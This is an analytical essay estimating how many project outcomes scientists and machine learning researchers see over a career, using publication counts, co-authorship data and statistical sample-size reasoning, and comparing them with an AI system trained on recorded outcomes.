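Astronomers publish early. *What Does a Successful Postdoctoral Fellowship Publication Record Look Like?* (2018) covers 133 winners of NASA's prize fellowships, who had a median of six first-author papers when they applied, as many as the typical life scientist had at the end of a postdoc. Even in this select group, first-author papers ranged from one to 15 and total papers from two to 76.

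The papers on a publication list can also differ greatly in size. In *Survival strategies for choosing the right postdoc position* (2014), Duncan Odom, who runs a laboratory in Cambridge, tells young biologists that a couple of good mid-level papers is a solid result for a doctorate, and that a serious faculty candidate needs one or two major papers from the postdoc. A postdoc who follows this advice might spend most of four years on one or two problems and produce the other papers from smaller projects.

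### Projects that trainees chose themselves

A student who carries out a supervisor's idea sees how it turns out and learns a lot about choosing experiments along the way. But the result mainly tests the supervisor's choice of problem. The student didn't choose that problem over others she might have worked on, so its success or failure is weak evidence of how well she would have chosen.

In the sciences, most doctoral problems seem to come at least partly from the supervisor. Larivière describes a survey of 104 graduate students in Québec in which supervisors had helped define the project in more than 92% of cases. The share was 95% in applied science and engineering, 88% in the social sciences and humanities, and 86% in pure science and mathematics. Helping to define a project can mean handing over a finished plan or improving a student's own idea, so the order in which students make their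 choices is probably more informative. Science students tend to choose a supervisor first and a topic afterwards, while students in the social sciences and humanities more often choose a topic and then look for a supervisor. Science students also often work on one part of a larger project, and many have trouble telling their own work apart from their supervisor's.

Publication records can't show for certain who had the idea for a paper. A solo paper is decent evidence that the idea was the author's own in mathematics, where papers have only 1.53 authors on average. Mihaljević-Brandt, Santamaría and Tullney (2016), in *The Effect of Gender in the Publication Patterns in Mathematics*, note that solo papers show that a young mathematician doesn't rely entirely on senior people for ideas. Looking for solo papers is nearly useless in the laboratory sciences, where about 99% of the Québec students'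 papers had more than one author.

The number of self-chosen projects is therefore a rough estimate. A laboratory scientist leads one or two published projects during her doctorate. Her supervisor usually supplies at least part of the problem, so she has probably chosen at most one of them. She then leads about four more as a postdoc. If a quarter to a half of those were her own idea, that adds one or two, for a total of one to three. Papers she didn't lead add almost nothing to this count, because someone else usually chose the problem.

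Philosophers may have had more practice choosing research problems than the faculty applicants in Fernandes's survey. The median philosopher has four articles when starting a first permanent job, about a third as many as the median applicant, but probably chose the problem for most of them.

The estimates below are for laboratory scientists who stay in research. They count each paper as one project and leave out abandoned projects.

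| Published projects, running total | Took part in | Led | Chose the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the doctorate | 3–5 | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| End of the postdoc | 10–15 | 5–7 | 1–3 |

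## How much machine learning researchers publish

Computer scientists who post papers to arXiv, a website for sharing research, were authors on an average of 2.36 papers a year in 2023–2025. AI professors averaged more than 4.5 a year at leading conferences alone, and one person had over 80 in 2023. The figures differ mostly because they cover different groups.

### Papers per author on arXiv

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, analysed computer science papers from 2010 to 2025. They used arXiv, a database of formal publications called DBLP, and submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Almost two thirds of their 852,481 arXiv papers carry an AI-related label, so the results are a reasonable guide to machine learning. Their analysis rests on an identity that holds for any set of papers:

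papers = authors × average fractional papers per author

For example, if ten people write five papers in a year with four authors on each, there are 20 author places, so the average person is on two papers by whole counting. Fractional counting gives each author a quarter of each paper, so the average person has half a paper, and the ten people's shares add up to five papers. The average fractional count is always the average whole count divided by the average team size, here two divided by four.

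The arXiv computer science figures are yearly averages:

| Measure | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per author, whole counting | 1.54 | 2.36 | +53% |
| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 | +80% |
| Papers per author, fractional counting | 0.58 | 0.50 | −15% |

Authors now appear on more papers, but each paper has more authors. Li and colleagues' growth rates imply that the annual number of papers rose about twelvefold between the two periods, while the number of authors rose about fourteenfold. The increase in papers therefore comes from more people doing research, and output per person, counting each paper once, has fallen slightly.

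The AI-related categories followed the same pattern. Papers per author rose by 70% and team size by 87%, while fractional output fell by about 10%. Teams had been growing for a long time before that. At NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, the number of authors per accepted paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024 (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026, *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*).

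The figure of 2.36 papers a year overstates how fast most people publish over a career because it leaves out everyone who posted nothing that year. A researcher who posts four papers one year and none the next publishes two a year, but the yearly averages include only her four-paper year. Li and colleagues also count reports and reviews posted to arXiv, which may contain no new result. Over all sixteen years, the average author in their data appeared on about 4.5 papers, because many people arrived recently or posted once or twice and stopped.

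### Newcomers and continuing authors

The average fractional output hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, but the people behind it changed a great deal. More than half of the authors who posted a computer science paper to arXiv in 2021 posted none in 2025, and newcomers made up about two thirds of the 2025 authors:

| Group | People | Fractional papers per person, 2021 | Fractional papers per person, 2025 |
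|---|---|---|---|
| First posted after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 |
| First posted before 2021, returned in 2025 | 36,574 | – | 0.49 |
| Posted in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Posted in 2021 only | 87,539 | 0.34 | – |

Continuing authors increased their output by 41%. Newcomers each produced about a third as much, and there were so many of them that the overall average stayed at about half a paper. Many of these newcomers are probably experienced researchers, since Li and colleagues found that roughly three quarters of the people who joined between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere.

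Continuing authors are more like the experienced researchers in the data-volume argument. If their papers had average-sized teams, 0.99 fractional papers would correspond to four to five papers a year by whole counting. But the group includes only people who published in both 2021 and 2025, which favours those who publish a lot. Some of the rise may also come from career stage, since a student in 2021 could be running a research group by 2025.

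The number of papers that researchers lead is lower and steadier. Li and colleagues ranked authors by their first-author papers in 2018–2020 and followed the top 5%. Among those who led at least one paper in both 2021 and 2025, the median was two in each year. The mean rose by about a third and the 90th percentile by two thirds, so a minority led many more papers.

Two first-author papers a year is about twice the rate of the life-science postdocs in Fernandes's survey. It is high even for machine learning, because it is the rate of the field's most productive first authors. It doesn't show how much professors publish, because they are usually listed as last authors.

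### Why conference regulars have higher counts

Machine learning conferences carry much of the prestige that journals have in other sciences, and the regulars at the big ones publish far more than the average arXiv author. In *Position*, a paper arguing that AI conferences have become unsustainable, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) put the rate for these regulars at more than 4.5 papers per person a year, about double the rate a decade earlier. They expect it to pass six by 2030 if the trend continues.

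They call this a per-author rate in their abstract, but it is a rate per professor. They divided the number of papers at 13 leading AI conferences, taken from CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments, by the number of "effective" faculty members in AI. A professor who works in both AI and computer systems counts as half a person in each. Students, postdocs and company researchers write many of these papers but aren't counted in the denominator.

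The same year's work in one laboratory can produce all these averages. Suppose a professor has five students, each of whom writes one paper a year with her. The laboratory publishes five papers, so the rate per professor is five. Those papers have ten authorships among six people, so the average per author is about 1.7 by whole counting and 0.8 by fractional counting.

Azad and Banu (2024), in *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, collected 87,137 papers from 11 conferences between 2014 and 2023. They defined a prolific author as someone with at least five papers at the same conference in the same year. At NeurIPS in 2023, more than 250 of over 13,000 authors met that threshold, or about 2%. At CVPR, the main computer vision conference, 1% of authors were on more than half of the 2023 papers.

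The most prolific author in 2023 had over 80 papers across the 11 conferences, or about one every four and a half days. Azad and Banu doubt that anyone can contribute substantially to 25 papers at one conference, let alone 80 in a year. A professor with a large group might still have suggested most of the problems and heard how each project ended, in which case the results would count as direct outcomes for her.

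Counting only people with longer careers makes less difference than counting only professors. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) covers conference and workshop papers sponsored by the ACM, the largest computing society, between 1990 and 2012. In 2012, authors averaged 1.4 papers, and 90% had one or two. Authors whose papers spanned at least five years averaged 1.7, and 90% had three or fewer. These figures are older than the others and exclude papers published outside the ACM, so they are probably too low for machine learning researchers today.

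| People counted | Papers per person per year, whole counting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ACM authors, 2012 | 1.4 | Blackburn and colleagues |
| ACM authors with papers spanning five or more years, 2012 | 1.7 | Blackburn and colleagues |
| Computer scientists who posted to arXiv, 2023–2025 | 2.36 | Li and colleagues |
| AI professors at 13 conferences, 2024 | over 4.5 | Chen and colleagues |
| Most prolific author at 11 conferences, 2023 | over 80 | Azad and Banu |

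The figure for professors is the most useful one for someone who runs a research group. Two or three papers a year is more realistic for a researcher who does most of her own experiments, though one who keeps publishing for many years will probably publish more than the arXiv average.

### Rejected papers and submission limits

Conference counts leave out finished projects that reviewers turned down. ICLR received 489 submissions in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025, and accepted between 26% and 33% each year, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Authors can revise a rejected paper and send it to another conference, so many of these projects are eventually published, but some never are. Of the 36,113 submissions in that study, 23% had no match in Semantic Scholar, a large database that also covers arXiv. Most of the missing papers had been rejected and never posted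 to arXiv.

Counting submissions avoids that gap, but it includes a paper twice if ICLR rejects it one year and the researcher resubmits it the next. The number of finished projects is between the number of acceptances and the number of submissions. For a researcher who submits six papers in a year and has two accepted, that could be anywhere from two to six projects.

Some conferences now limit how many papers a person can submit. The general AI conference IJCAI allows eight a year, and Azad and Banu credit this limit for the stable size of its programme. Prolific authors contribute to less than 3% of IJCAI papers. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) gives several other examples:

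- ICCV, a computer vision conference, allowed 25 papers per author in 2025.
- PVLDB, a database journal, allows twelve a year and two a month.
- IJCAI's 2026 conference, held jointly with its European counterpart, charges $100 per submission unless none of the authors appears on another one.

For 2027, ICLR lets an author be on only one submission that has no eligible reviewer among its authors, according to Li and colleagues.

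Chen and colleagues object that submission limits leave the pressure to publish in place and can hurt junior researchers who need a longer publication list. The limits probably matter little for estimating experience, because a cap of 25 affects hardly anyone and a researcher who reaches a cap of eight can send her ninth paper to another conference.

### Whether AI writing tools raise output

If AI tools let researchers write papers faster, recent publication counts could overstate how much experience a typical career used to provide, and future counts could be higher still. In *Scientific production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints (papers shared before formal publication) posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a detector to recognise abstracts written with a language model and counted an author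 as an adopter from the month of her first flagged paper. Compared with similar authors who had no flagged papers, adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv, a biology site, and 60% on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, as one would expect if the tools mainly help people who write in a second language.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this way of dating adoption produces a rise even when the tools have no effect. If a detector flags a quarter of all papers at random, an author who posts one paper in a month has a 25% chance of being flagged, and an author who posts three has a 58% chance. The supposed month of adoption therefore tends to be one in which the author posted more papers than usual.

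The month before adoption has the opposite problem, because by definition it contains no flagged paper. If an author's papers arrive at random at a steady rate and the detector flags a quarter of them, she averages three quarters of her usual output in that month. When her output returns to normal, it appears to have risen by a third. This false gain depends only on the share of papers that the detector flags, and it grows with that share.

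Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and reran it with flags unrelated to AI. The original method gave an average rise of about 43%, compared with about 45% when they flagged papers that used the words "data", "paper" or "find", and about 35% when they flagged papers at random. The original detector gave 12% on papers from before ChatGPT, which they attribute to it flagging fewer papers in those years. RITM, Renault's research institute, reports that *PNAS* has since published the comment.

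This is a strong objection to the 36% estimate for arXiv, because flags with no information about AI use produce a rise of the same size. Renault and colleagues say explicitly that they don't rule out a real effect, so whether the tools raise output at all remains an open question. Kusumegi and colleagues had warned that their study didn't establish cause and that authors might adopt the tools when they were already busy. Both teams excluded the main AI subfields, so neither result applies directly to machine learning researchers.

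Other evidence suggests a modest change in output per person up to 2025. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that output per author on arXiv had risen since November 2022, mostly because teams had grown, and that papers didn't seem to contain more results, judging by figures, tables and theorems. Li and colleagues attribute about 99% of the growth in computer science papers between 2022 and 2025 to growth in the number of authors under fractional counting, and 91% under first-author counting. The remaining growth under first-author counting is a real increase in papers led per person, but their data don't link it to AI tools.

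These figures may already be out of date. Kusumegi and colleagues used data from before reasoning models were released, and they expected later systems to have much larger effects. The share of arXiv papers with a single author had fallen for years, but *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026) finds that it has begun to rise. If AI tools are starting to replace co-authors, fractional output per person could rise quickly.

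More papers also wouldn't necessarily mean more outcomes to learn from. If a project takes 26 weeks and an AI tool saves three weeks of writing, a researcher who spends the saved time on new projects can finish about 13% more of them. If she instead uses the tool to split each project into two papers, her publication count doubles, but she has no more outcomes to learn from.

### Projects that stay inside companies

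Paper counts are least reliable for people like the supervisor in Aschenbrenner's anecdote, because much of the research at leading AI companies never becomes public. If he published no papers in a year, the arXiv averages for that year would leave him out instead of counting him as zero.

The available data cover only the research that companies publish. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports that 7% of AI articles published between 2017 and 2022 had authors from private companies, compared with 3% of articles in all fields. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) recorded whether each of 56,800 papers from five AI conferences had an author from industry, to study how affiliation affects the way researchers document their work. We can't work out from these counts how many projects a company researcher works on for each paper,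 which is the ratio needed to correct a publication count.

A survey of company researchers or the companies' own experiment logs could supply that ratio. Without either, a paper count for someone in industry is best read as a minimum, and the true number of projects could be several times higher. Academics' paper counts also leave out abandoned projects, but they understate the total less because academics have much stronger reasons to publish the projects they finish.

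## From papers to outcomes: estimating the number for a whole career

A machine learning researcher with ten active years has probably followed about two dozen projects closely enough to learn how they turned out, and chosen the problem for seven or eight of them. Other reasonable assumptions give anywhere from four to 72 projects. A scientist who publishes every year for sixteen years reaches about 90 projects, and a very prolific laboratory head reaches several hundred.

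To estimate first-hand outcomes from paper counts, we have to allow for co-authors who saw little of the work and for projects that never became papers. We also have to decide how much to add for the many experiments within a single project.

### What a co-author learns

Whole counting assumes that every co-author learned how the project turned out, while fractional counting assumes that each of five co-authors learned a fifth of it. Statements of who did what give a better idea of the truth. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, analysed these statements for 117,211 papers in PLOS ONE, a journal that covers most of the sciences and has its authors choose from a standard list of 14 roles. They grouped the roles into six tasks:

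| Task | Average share of a paper's authors who took part, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|
| Writing | 79% |
| Execution (running the study, analysing and checking results) | 66% |
| Ideation (forming the idea or designing the method) | 65% |
| Data and coding | 43% |
| Coordination | 39% |
| Funding and resources | 29% |

A research outcome counts as direct only for a person who helped choose the project (ideation) or carry it out (execution). At least two thirds of authors helped carry out the project, and some of the others will have contributed ideas without running anything. The average paper had 6.2 authors, so splitting credit equally would give each of them 16% of an outcome, which is too low by a factor of about four.

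Two thirds may still be too high, because contribution statements record only whether someone took part, not how much they did. A colleague who suggested a control group in one meeting and a student who spent two years on the study can both appear under ideation. *How do research faculty in the biosciences evaluate paper authorship criteria?* cites a survey in which almost two thirds of authors did not entirely agree with their own stated contribution. *And the credit goes to …* finds that honorary authorship, which credits people who did not contribute, is common among social scientists. *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine* reports a survey of researchers in those fields, in which the last author of 3.8% of the studies was the group's most senior member and hadn't contributed. I'll take two thirds as the central estimate, since some errors make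 it too high and others too low.

Fractional counting is more useful for measuring work, which co-authors really do divide. Equal shares are a poor description of that division, however. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, ranks authors by their likely contribution, with the first author at the top, the last author second and the others in the order listed. The method then averages over every way of dividing the work that respects the ranking. On a paper with *n* authors, the person ranked *i* gets:

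share = (1/*n*) × (1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*n*)

For a paper with five authors, Leibel's shares are 46% for the first author, 26% for the last, and 16%, 9% and 4% for the three in between. These differ a lot from equal shares of 20%, but a scientist's total over many papers is often similar. A scientist with 30 five-author papers, first on eight and in the middle on the rest, gets credit for six papers by equal shares and about 5.8 by Leibel's.

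Leibel used this method on researchers at Western institutions who had published for at least ten years, comparing people who started in 1996–1999 with people who started in 2011–2014. Depending on the field, the later group appeared on 22% to 46% more papers in their first ten years, but those papers had 39% to 62% more authors. After adjusting for shared work, the change in output ranged from −9% to +8%, and the one clear increase, in chemistry and materials science, disappeared under other reasonable methods. Young scientists now seem to do about as much work as their predecessors but spread it over more projects, so they probably see more projects end but see less of the work within each one.

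AI tools may be weakening the link between authorship and experience. Bianchini and Coroama found that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, fewer people took part in each task than earlier trends implied, and each person covered a narrower range of tasks. The changes were concentrated in teams that had never published together as a group. The shift is small so far. The share of authors involved in ideation fell from 67% in 2018–2019 to 65% in 2024–2025. Every team got access to the tools at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group and can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. If the trend continues, being listed as an author on a paper will mean less first-hand experience than it used to.

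### Projects that never became papers

To correct for abandoned work, we would ideally know how many projects scientists start for each one they publish. I know of no good measurement of this ratio outside clinical trials, which researchers often register in advance. Trials follow a fixed protocol, so they are a poor guide to laboratory projects, which scientists can drop after two months.

The closest figure for machine learning comes from *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, where the data work out to about 1.3 ICLR submissions for each one with a match in Semantic Scholar. The study matched papers by title and allowed a gap of two years, so it would miss a paper that came out later or under a very different title. Resubmitted papers also count twice, both as submissions and as matches.

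The figure is higher for clinical research in Britain. Nearly half of the theses in the 39-university study led to no traceable publication, which is 1.9 finished theses for each one that led to a paper. Many of these students were probably doctors who went back to treating patients and had little reason to publish, so the ratio is likely to be lower for people who stay in research.

Both figures are based on finished work, so they leave out abandoned work. How much the abandoned work would add depends on what counts as a project. Suppose a doctoral student tries six ideas. She drops three within a month and another after five months, and publishes the remaining two. If an attempt has to last more than a month to count, she has had three projects for two papers, a ratio of 1.5. If every attempt counts, the ratio is 3.

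The reason for stopping a project also matters. A scientist who gives up after five months because her explanation failed every test learns something about her choice of problem. If she stops because the computing budget ran out, she learns very little, and the project arguably had no outcome.

I use 1.5 projects per paper as the central estimate, with a high of 3 and a low of 0.75, which is below one because some projects yield several papers. The central estimate may be too high for someone who is usually a middle author. Teams often bring in extra collaborators once a project is going well, so those people see fewer of the failures.

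If a scientist learns the outcome of two thirds of the projects behind her papers, and there are 1.5 projects for each paper, she learns one outcome per paper. An uncorrected whole count of her papers is therefore a decent estimate of the number of projects she has followed, but only because its two errors happen to cancel at these central estimates.

### What a hundred related experiments are worth

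If a scientist works on 20 projects with 100 experiments each, they see 2,000 results. That gives them less experience than 2,000 independent results would, because experiments in the same project share a hypothesis, a dataset, a codebase and often the same mistakes. If someone mislabelled the data, for example, all 100 experiments in a project can fail.

Statisticians meet the same problem when a survey interviews several people in each village, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. They deal with it by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones:

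effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the total number of experiments, *m* is the number in each project, and *r* is the correlation between results from the same project. This correlation is also the share of the variation in results due to differences between projects. With 20 projects of 100 experiments each and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 2,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 2,000 / 30.7, or about 65.

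If a project has 100 experiments and the correlation between their results is 0.3, 30% of the variance is common to the whole project and 70% is specific to individual experiments. Averaging the 100 results shrinks the individual part to 0.7% but leaves the shared 30% unchanged. The average therefore has 0.307 times the variance of a single result, which makes the project equivalent to 1/0.307, or about 3.3, independent experiments. Twenty such projects are equivalent to about 65 independent experiments.

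Running more experiments in each project barely raises the effective sample size. With 1,000 experiments per project, the scientist would have seen 20,000 results, but the effective sample size would rise only from 65 to 66.5. With 20 projects and a correlation of 0.3, it can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. Doubling the number of projects doubles the effective sample size.

The correlation matters a great deal, and 0.3 is an assumption. These are the values for 2,000 experiments in 20 projects:

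| Correlation within a project | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 336 |
| 0.1 | 183 |
| 0.3 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 |

The formula measures how well someone could estimate a single quantity, such as how often a certain kind of experiment works. Scientists learn many things from a project, and some of these would be much the same on any project. For example, someone who has launched 2,000 training runs knows a lot about how they crash.

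The discount also applies to machines. At the same correlation, a company archive of a million experiments from 1,000 projects would have an effective sample size of about 3,300, which is still far more than any one person has.

### Choosing problems and choosing experiments

The right correlation between experiments in the same project depends on the question. If the question is whether the problem was worth choosing, all the experiments share one answer, so the correlation is 1 and 20 projects give 20 outcomes. If the question is whether a particular kind of test can separate two explanations, the correlation may be quite low, and the same 20 projects could give hundreds of outcomes. The first kind of outcome is strategic and the second is tactical, matching the two kinds of taste.

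In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah estimates that a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on her taste each year. Three a year would make 30 in ten years, close to the two dozen that publication counts suggest. This is one researcher's impression, from what he calls a rough note, but it provides a check on the strategic count without relying on any database.

Tactical outcomes arrive much faster. A researcher who finishes two experiments a week for 48 weeks a year will have run 960 in ten years.

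A scientist sees even fewer outcomes at the level of a whole research direction. Olah warns that researchers often end up on a problem through circumstance and then find it hard to move on. He suggests that every year or two they take a week or two to ask what they would work on if they were starting afresh. Someone who follows this advice chooses a direction five to ten times in a decade, and someone who doesn't may choose once or twice.

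Researchers also reject far more problems than they try. Olah thinks a person who puts effort into brainstorming will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tests. If she follows 24 projects, she may have turned down hundreds or thousands of others. She learns whether she was right to reject one only if someone else tries it, so Olah recommends watching closely when that happens.

A paper can come out on time and have no effect on anyone's work, so publication doesn't show whether the problem was worth choosing. If it takes five years to find out, a researcher with ten active years knows the answer for only about half of her projects.

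Co-authors can learn different things from the same paper. In the biosciences, the first author usually does most of the experiments and the last author runs the laboratory. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) estimates who wrote which parts of a paper from the macros (typesetting shortcuts) that different authors use. First authors concentrate on technical sections such as methods and results, while last authors mainly contribute to the introduction and discussion. A student therefore sees many tactical outcomes from a few projects, while her supervisor sees strategic outcomes from many projects in much less detail.

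A scientist's projects can also resemble one another, especially if she specialises. Suppose the outcomes of her 20 projects have a correlation of 0.1 because they share a field, and she wants to know how well her judgment would carry over to a different field. The formula gives 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about seven independent outcomes. This reduction doesn't apply if she plans to stay in her field, because what the projects have in common is then part of what she needs to learn.

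### Four careers

The table below applies these corrections to four careers. I use "projects followed" for projects whose outcome the person learned first-hand.

| Career | Papers, whole counting | Projects followed | Problems chosen | Experiments seen | Effective sample size of those experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average completed career | 12 | 12 | 4–5 | 450 | 38 |
| Machine learning researcher, ten active years | 24 | 24 | 7–8 | 750 | 74 |
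| Scientist who publishes every year for 16 years | 94 | 94 | 28–87 | 2,800 | 290 |
| Very prolific laboratory head, 16 years | 528 | 528 | 160–490 | 5,300 | 1,430 |

The number of projects followed equals the number of papers because the two corrections cancel. For the other columns, I assume that each project has 100 experiments, which its authors divide equally, and that results within a project have a correlation of 0.3. I assume four authors per paper for the average career and five for the last two rows. For the machine learning researcher, I use the team size of 4.75 that Li and colleagues found on arXiv, which gives her five fractional papers in ten years.

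The lower figures for problems chosen come from fractional counting. If one person chose the problem for each project, the average author chose it for 1/*k* of her projects, where *k* is the number of authors. Senior scientists choose more often. In the orthopaedic survey, the last author supplied the concept, supervision and overall responsibility in 61.4% of studies. The upper figures in the last two rows apply this share to everything the person published.

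The averages that Huang and colleagues found for men and women work out to about 12 papers per career across their whole sample. A life scientist has roughly that many when applying for faculty jobs, so the average completed career looks a lot like one that ended around the time the scientist would have started choosing problems freely. Four or five chosen problems may therefore be too high an estimate for the average career.

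**The machine learning researcher.** Two dozen papers in ten years is a lot compared with other sciences. The early-career researchers in Fanelli and Larivière's sample averaged about 18 in fifteen years, or 12 in ten. Leibel's figures imply that the earlier group published only about four or five each in their first ten years, because the later group's increase of 22% to 46% amounted to one or two papers per person. That is probably too low, because Leibel kept only people whose records matched completely in two databases, and longer publication lists are more likely to contain a mismatch.

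Ioannidis and colleagues found that scientists who published every year for sixteen years had a median of 94 publications. At that pace, a scientist would reach about 206 in 35 years. If a fifth of the publications were reviews and comments, excluding them would lower the sixteen-year figure from 94 to about 75.

For the very prolific laboratory head, I used the 99th percentile of the same group, which is 528 items in sixteen years, or 33 a year. If she spends 20 hours a week on her group's research, she has about 29 hours a year for each project. That is enough to know why the group chose the problem and how it turned out, but not enough to follow every experiment, so I assumed she looks closely at ten experiments per project instead of giving her an equal share of 100.

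Team structure explains part of a total like hers. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used 89,575 self-reports to separate co-authors who lead, by directing and presenting the research, from those who support it, by collecting, analysing and discussing data. They found that hierarchical teams raise the output of the people at the top.

Few people publish at this rate for long. In 2025, about 2,500 of the 308,583 people who posted a computer science paper to arXiv had more than four fractional papers, which means at least 19 papers with teams of average size. Only 558 of them had also been above four in 2021.

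### Which assumptions matter most

The choice of career matters far more than any of the corrections. The laboratory head has followed 44 times as many projects as the average person whose career has ended, while changing a single correction within reasonable limits moves the answer by a factor of about two or three. For the machine learning researcher, changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Projects followed |
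|---|---|
| Central estimate | 24 |
| She learns from only an equal share of each project (1 in 4.75) | 8 |
| She learns from every project | 36 |
| Three projects for every four papers | 12 |
| Three projects for every paper | 48 |
| She publishes as much as arXiv authors who posted in both 2021 and 2025 | 47 |
| She stays active for 30 years | 72 |

The correction for co-authorship matters slightly more than the one for abandoned projects. Its range, 8 to 36, spans a factor of 4.5, while the range for abandoned projects, 12 to 48, spans a factor of four. The lowest co-authorship figure is also the least believable, because it assumes that co-authors divide the knowledge of how a project ended between them. Without that figure, abandoned projects become the largest source of uncertainty.

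The figure of 47 is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that she matches these continuing authors' 2025 output every year for a decade, and they produced much less in 2021.

She has followed about four projects if both corrections take their lowest values and 72 if both take their highest. An AI system trained on 5,000 recorded outcomes would have seen about 70 to 1,300 times as many as she has, with a central estimate of about 200 times.

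Her tactical experience depends mainly on the correlation. Her 750 experiments have an effective sample size of 74 if the correlation is 0.3, 186 if it is 0.1, and about 47 if it is 0.5. The number of experiments per project hardly matters. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 gives her 7,500 experiments in ten years but increases the effective sample size only from 74 to 79.

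## How much a few dozen outcomes can teach

A scientist who has finished 40 projects, 12 of them successfully, has a success rate of 30%, but her underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%. To prove that one topic suits her better than another, she would usually need more projects than she can finish in a career. She can still choose well with much less evidence, especially if she knew a lot about her field before she started.

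### Estimating a hit rate

A person's hit rate is the share of her projects that succeed by some stated standard, such as producing a paper that other groups build on. Luck affects any short record, so the rate she observes will differ from the rate she would have if she could run thousands of projects. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the usual formula for how large the difference is likely to be:

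margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of projects. For 12 hits in 40 projects, the square root is 0.072 and the margin is 0.142, or about 14 percentage points either way. This is a 95% interval, which means that if many scientists calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Outcomes | Who might have this many | 95% interval around a 30% hit rate |
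|---|---|---|
| 24 | Machine learning researcher, ten active years | 12% to 48% |
| 40 | The same researcher after about 17 years | 16% to 44% |
| 94 | Scientist who publishes every year for 16 years | 21% to 39% |
| 528 | Very prolific laboratory head | 26% to 34% |
| 5,000 | AI system trained on recorded outcomes | 29% to 31% |

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of projects, so halving it takes four times as many. A margin of five points would take about 323 projects, or roughly 134 years at the machine learning researcher's pace. The formula also assumes the projects are independent. If they resemble one another, the effective sample size is smaller and the interval is wider.

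She chooses even fewer problems herself, seven or eight in ten years, so a worse judge of problems can easily have a better record after a decade. Someone whose true hit rate is 30% has a 26% chance of getting at most one hit in eight tries, while someone whose true rate is 10% has a 19% chance of getting two or more.

### Comparing two topics

A scientist probably cares less about her overall hit rate than about which kinds of project tend to work. Suppose one topic has a true hit rate of 20% and another has 40%. Statisticians usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the data will show a statistically significant difference if there is one. With rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and an average of *p̄*, the number of projects needed in each topic is:

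*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This comes to 82 projects per topic. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, lists 83. Two topics would take over 160 projects, or nearly 70 years of the machine learning researcher's work. If the rates were 20% and 30%, she would need 295 projects in each topic.

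With 20 projects in each topic, the standard error of the difference (its typical error due to luck) is √(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/20), or 0.141. The true difference of 0.2 is 1.41 standard errors, but the test requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. That will happen about 29% of the time. In the other 71% of cases, she would finish 40 projects without a conclusive result.

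But a record too short to reach statistical significance can still be a decent basis for choosing the next project. If a scientist picks whichever of two topics has the better record, and tosses a coin when they tie, she will pick the right one about 92% of the time after 20 projects in each and about 75% of the time after five in each.

Her task gets harder with more options. Suppose she has tried five projects in each of eight topics, and one topic has a hit rate of 40% while the other seven have 20%. The best topic will have the best record only about 39% of the time, if ties are broken at random, though that is still about three times the chance of picking it blindly.

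### When one success outweighs the rest

These calculations treat all hits as equal, but a small share of papers receives a large share of citations, the usual rough measure of influence. Suppose, as a simple example, that 98% of projects are worth one unit and the other 2% are breakthroughs worth 100. A scientist who finishes 40 projects has a 45% chance of no breakthrough, a 36% chance of exactly one, and a 19% chance of more. Her total is 40 units with no breakthrough and 139 with one, in which case the breakthrough makes up 72% of the total. Two scientists with identical judgment can therefore have totals that differ by a factor of three or more.

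Rare successes also make topics harder to compare. If breakthroughs make up 2% of projects in one topic and 4% in another, detecting the difference would take about 1,140 projects in each, by the power formula. The same difficulty applies to machines, because 5,000 outcomes would include only about 100 breakthroughs at a rate of 2%.

A learner can get around this by learning from modest successes, which are much more common. That works if modest and large successes have the same causes. If breakthroughs come from odd or risky projects that usually fail, a scientist who learns from her modest successes will learn to avoid the projects that might have mattered most.

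### Why more features need more examples

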